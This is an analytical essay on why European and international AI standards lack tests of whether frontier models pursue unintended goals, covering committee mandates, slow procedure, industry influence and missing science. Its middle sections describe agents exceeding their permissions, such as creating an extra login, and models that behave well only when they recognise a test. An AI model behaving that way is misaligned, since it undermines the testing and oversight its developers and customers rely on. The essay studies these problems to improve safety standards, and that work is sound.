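Auditors of frontier developers mostly check whether a company follows its own rules, because no standards body has published a test of a model's goals. Standards committees may have left out such a test because nobody asked for it, because they take years to agree, because companies have too much influence over them, or because nobody yet knows how to run one. The right remedy depends on the reason. A new request from the Commission would not help much if nobody knew how to test a model's goals. Better science could provide a test, but that would achieve little if companies could keep it out of the standards.

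### Mandate

The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, which providers assess against an intended purpose, so JTC 21 can fulfill it without considering a general-purpose model's goals. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, conventional risk management standards assume a specific use, but a general-purpose model has no intended purpose or a very broad one. They contrast this with medical devices. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based devices received the EU's CE mark without AI-specific standards, and more than half were for radiology. Regulators could judge most of these devices because each did a narrow job with well-defined data. The developer of the hypothetical agent can't list its possible mistakes in the same way, because it doesn't know what tasks customers will set.

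The European Commission also limits the kind of requirement JTC 21 can write. In February 2026 it described its review criteria to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Under these criteria, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. They should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A clause requiring providers to "consider whether the model's goals are safe" would probably fail this review, because two assessors could easily disagree about whether a provider had complied.

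Committees may also doubt their authority to set a pass level. Pouget and Zuhdi found that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. A committee could reasonably raise the same objection to deciding how often an agent may exceed its permissions.

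But the European standards organisations can also write standards on their own initiative (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, *Standard Setting*, last updated July 2025). ETUC reports that JTC 21 is working on competence requirements for AI ethicists, which are not among the ten areas the Commission requested. The international committee, SC 42, doesn't depend on the Commission. Its projects include standards on AI-enhanced nudging and on teams of people and machines, so it could have written one on models' goals. The Commission's mandate therefore explains the European omission much better than the international one.

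### Procedure

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. They report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Pouget and Zuhdi put the usual time at about three years and say an update often takes more than five.

EN 18286, the European quality management standard, was adopted in July 2026, 38 months after the Commission's first request. In that time, OpenAI alone released models including GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If the committee had started by designing a test for the chatbots of 2023, many of the products on the market would have been agents by the time it finished.

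Some of those 38 months were spent on a dispute over content. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that a disagreement over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. An expert on both committees told the group that large technology companies had pushed for the international standard. Slow procedure and industry influence can therefore produce the same delay.

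The search for consensus can also change what a standard contains. National bodies sometimes make contradictory demands when they comment on a draft, and a country may vote against the standard if the working group rejects its comment. Pouget and colleagues note that a group may leave out very controversial material, even if the standard then no longer covers everything in the request. A clause on models' goals could be dropped this way, and outsiders might never know that anyone had proposed it, because working drafts are confidential.

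JTC 21 has tried to speed up its work. In December 2025, ETUC described a new calendar that put strict time limits on resolving comments. The limits should help JTC 21 finish sooner, but could make omissions more likely if the experts run out of time to settle a difficult clause.

The slow process of writing standards better explains why a standard lacks a test than why it doesn't mention a hazard. A test can become outdated when models change, but a statement that a model may pursue unintended goals will remain accurate for years. SC 42's 2024 outline on generative AI describes a model that acts differently under supervision. That description is still relevant two years later, although the document remains a draft.

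### Participation

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so estimates of its makeup rely on what members say about themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online profiles and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

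JTC 21 surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. A few months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still represented the majority.

The two counts may be compatible, but neither establishes whether companies have a majority. If the consultants in the campaign group's sample described themselves as independent, only the 54 corporate representatives would count as industry, and 62 per cent of the sample would be outside industry. ETUC also cautions that the survey may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry, the share among all 195 people could be from 38 to 63 per cent, depending on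 the 49 who did not answer.

Having a majority also matters less than having time and holding the right positions. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people generously to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. National bodies hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. According to the same report, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national body has agreed.

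The Commission mainly replied that standards need technical expertise from industry and that companies are their main users. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups, because these would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. It also pointed out that an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, including with a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, was more willing to concede the problem, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

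The European Ombudsman accepted that the European Commission had clarified its role in overseeing the process. But in April 2026 she raised remaining concerns about access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She called for more openness in November. Her inquiry concerns how transparent the process is and does not establish that companies weakened any particular clause.

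Some evidence suggests that industry influences how strict standards are. The expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying often kept ISO/IEC provisions as recommendations because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". This would fit ISO/IEC 42001, whose testing guidance is almost entirely recommendations. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and the companies did not get their way on quality management in Europe, where the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. None of this evidence shows that a company blocked a proposed requirement on models' goals.

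The committees may lack people who would propose a clause on a model's goals. Roberts and Ziosi report that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work. Their absence makes it less likely that they blocked such a clause from within, but it also deprived the committees of some of the people who know most about testing for unintended goals. The civil society groups the Commission names as active include 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. More experts from groups like these could well strengthen the rules on bias without adding anything about an agent that creates an extra login for itself.

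### Missing science

In established fields, a standard can rely on long experience and an agreed measurement. A food laboratory, for example, can test a sample for lead and compare the result with a limit. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely to produce similar numerical limits, because the field is too diverse and has no comparable experience with its products. Pouget and Zuhdi add that engineers can break conventional software into components and check each one, but have to judge most machine learning systems by testing the whole system. Such tests are a weak guide to how a system will behave in new situations. Companies that had logged more than a million miles with driverless cars still had unacceptable accidents.

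More research would not remove every disagreement. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, Tartaro argues that technical standards cannot supply the means to implement vague and contestable requirements. For example, one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees noted that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. People may similarly disagree about which goals are safe, although few would object to requiring an agent to stay within its permissions and report what it did.

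#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes evidence about goals especially hard to collect. A test of the hypothetical agent is useful only if the agent behaves as it would at work. An agent with an unintended goal could have a reason to behave well when it recognises a test, because the developer might retrain it after a violation. An agent without such a goal would also behave well, so the developer would see the same result either way.

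Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. This shows that awareness can rise during training, but a developer cannot use a single run of an older model to determine how often a current model recognises tests.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The developer's 200 clean runs originally ruled out violation rates above about 1.5 per cent. Suppose that the agent recognises a share *a* of the tests, chosen at random, and never commits a violation in those. In the other tests it behaves as it would at work. The limit then becomes 1.5 per cent divided by (1 − *a*):

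| Share of tests the agent recognises | Highest real violation rate still consistent with 200 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| 20.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 15% |
| All | No limit |

If the agent recognised tests at random, a recognition rate of 20.6 per cent would cause only a small loss, which the developer could make up for with about 50 more runs. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Suppose that only one task in five gives the agent any reason to leave its scope, and that it recognises exactly those tasks as tests because the opportunity looks planted. It would recognise only 20 per cent of the tests, but the developer could learn nothing from the clean runs about whether the agent commits violations at work.

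The developer also has to measure *a*. It can count how often the agent's written reasoning mentions being tested, but this misses tests the agent recognises without saying so. Training the agent not to mention tests would lower the count but might not make the agent less aware of them. Tests can also make an agent look less safe than it is, because an agent that thinks a task is a game may take risks it would avoid in real work.

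#### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a way to check whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Researchers can look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the same tasks again. The hypothetical agent might commit no violations in 200 normal runs but 6 in 200 runs with the activity suppressed. If suppression made no difference, the chance of such a split would be only about 1.5 per cent, so the developer would have good reason to doubt the clean runs. The developer would still need a comparison with runs that disturb unrelated activity by the same amount, because the interference itself could make the agent behave badly.

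In an alignment audit, investigators might search the training data for rewards that favour the wrong outcome, examine the model's internal activity, and question it in many settings. A laboratory could test the audit on models with planted hidden goals, and a committee could specify that test in a standard. If investigators found the goal in all of 29 such models, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that they would find more than 90 per cent of planted goals, though perhaps far fewer of those that arise by accident.

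Missing science is therefore a good explanation for why the standards don't include a test for goals, but it doesn't explain why they don't require comparing an agent's reports with a server's logs, which needs no new science. Developers can also measure how often an agent acts outside its scope, as OpenAI apparently did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Leaving the test to the state of the art

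Some experts think standards bodies should leave such tests to others. Roberts and Ziosi argue that the bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and management processes, while AI safety institutes and industry consortia write the detailed technical specifications. For example, a standard could require an evaluation, and a consortium could supply the benchmark. The consortium could then update the benchmark in months without the standard having to be revised.

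Roberts and Ziosi also considered whether newer organisations should replace the traditional bodies, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this because internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, whereas AI companies have less reason to agree on rules that mainly protect other people. They were not convinced by faster procedures within ISO either, since these would still be slow compared with AI development and could make it easier for companies to capture the process.

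There is a good technical argument for letting auditors choose the test instead of fixing it in the standard. A developer who knows a test in advance can train a model to pass it, so a test that stayed fixed for five years could become less informative every year. If the standard names no method, an auditor can ask for the best one available.

The state of the art may not include an accepted test of whether a model's goals are safe. The AI Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Pouget and colleagues explain that legislators expected standards to describe it. If a standard instead refers the provider back to the state of the art, the provider is left to choose what to do. Most methods for finding hidden goals are also probably too experimental to count as the state of the art for high-risk systems, so relying on the state of the art works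 better under the EU's code of practice, which defines the term more strictly.

A standard that is neutral about methods can still cover specific hazards. It can require developers to look for unintended goals and let them choose the test, just as a fire code can require an alarm without specifying a brand.

### What a frontier safety standard could require

Existing proposals contain several parts of a frontier safety standard, but none of those described here was written with models' goals in mind. Pouget and Zuhdi want standards to state whether they apply to general-purpose models. They also want developers to give companies that build on a model consistent information about its training data, capabilities and limitations. Their precedent is IEC 62304, a medical software standard that requires manufacturers to assess any ready-made software they use, and to do their own risk analysis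 and tests if the supplier's documents are inadequate.

Combined with Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, these ideas suggest a short standard that changes rarely and a technical specification that changes often. For alignment, the standard could require a developer to:

- assess whether the model pursues outcomes other than the intended ones, including when it appears to believe that nobody is watching
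- check the model's reports against records that the model cannot edit
- set a limit on hidden violations before testing begins
- estimate how often the model recognised a test, and explain how this affects the results
- give known violations and untested conditions to companies that build on the model

The specification would list current test methods and their known error rates. Safety institutes could revise it, for instance every six months, while the committee left the standard itself unchanged. An outside check would still have to come from a law, a contract or a separate certification scheme.

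Under such a standard, the hypothetical developer would have to tell the hiring company about the 4 violations before retraining. It would also have to explain why it trusted the results of the 200 clean runs, and "the agent did not mention being tested" would be a weak explanation. The developer could still release the model, but the hiring company would have this information before buying it.

A committee could write most of this now. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest technical reports as a quicker alternative to full standards, but a technical report could only describe the problem. Roberts and Ziosi point to NIST's "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST develops with outside contributors to speed up formal standardization. A zero draft on evaluation awareness would give SC 42 a text to start from.

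### Comparing the explanations

Documents written under different conditions offer a rough test of the four explanations:

| Document | Does it focus on general-purpose models or agents? | Do national bodies have to agree? | Does it name unsafe goals or related behaviour? | Does it set a test and pass level for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European draft on risk management | No | Yes | Not in the public sample | No |
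| SC 42's outline on generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NIST's October 2026 practices | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The three documents that focus on general-purpose models or agents all name the hazard, which supports the mandate explanation. SC 42's outline includes the hazard despite the need for national agreement. That need probably helps explain why the outline is still a draft, since independent experts wrote the code in nine months.

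The code's final safety chapter lists deception, power-seeking and misalignment, so industry influence did not keep the hazard out of the code either. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory had expected model providers to do most of the work on the code and said the result would probably be a checklist. Companies may still have influenced how much discretion the chapter leaves them.

Four documents are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in date as well as mandate. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's main framework appeared in 2023, before agents were in wide use, and may have been written without much thought about models' goals. NIST's practices followed well-publicised incidents in 2026. The newer documents may name the hazard because more people had become worried about it, regardless of their mandates.

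None of the four documents sets a test and a pass level, even though their mandates and procedures differ. The most likely reason is that the science needed to set them is missing. But companies could comment on most of these documents and have an interest in choosing their own limits, so their influence could also explain the omission. This second explanation is most plausible for limits on hidden violations, because developers can already measure those violations.

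Minutes and rejected proposals from the committees could help distinguish between the two explanations, which is a practical reason for the openness the Ombudsman has called for. If researchers published a validated test with known error rates and the committees still left it out of their next revisions, a lack of science would no longer be a good explanation.
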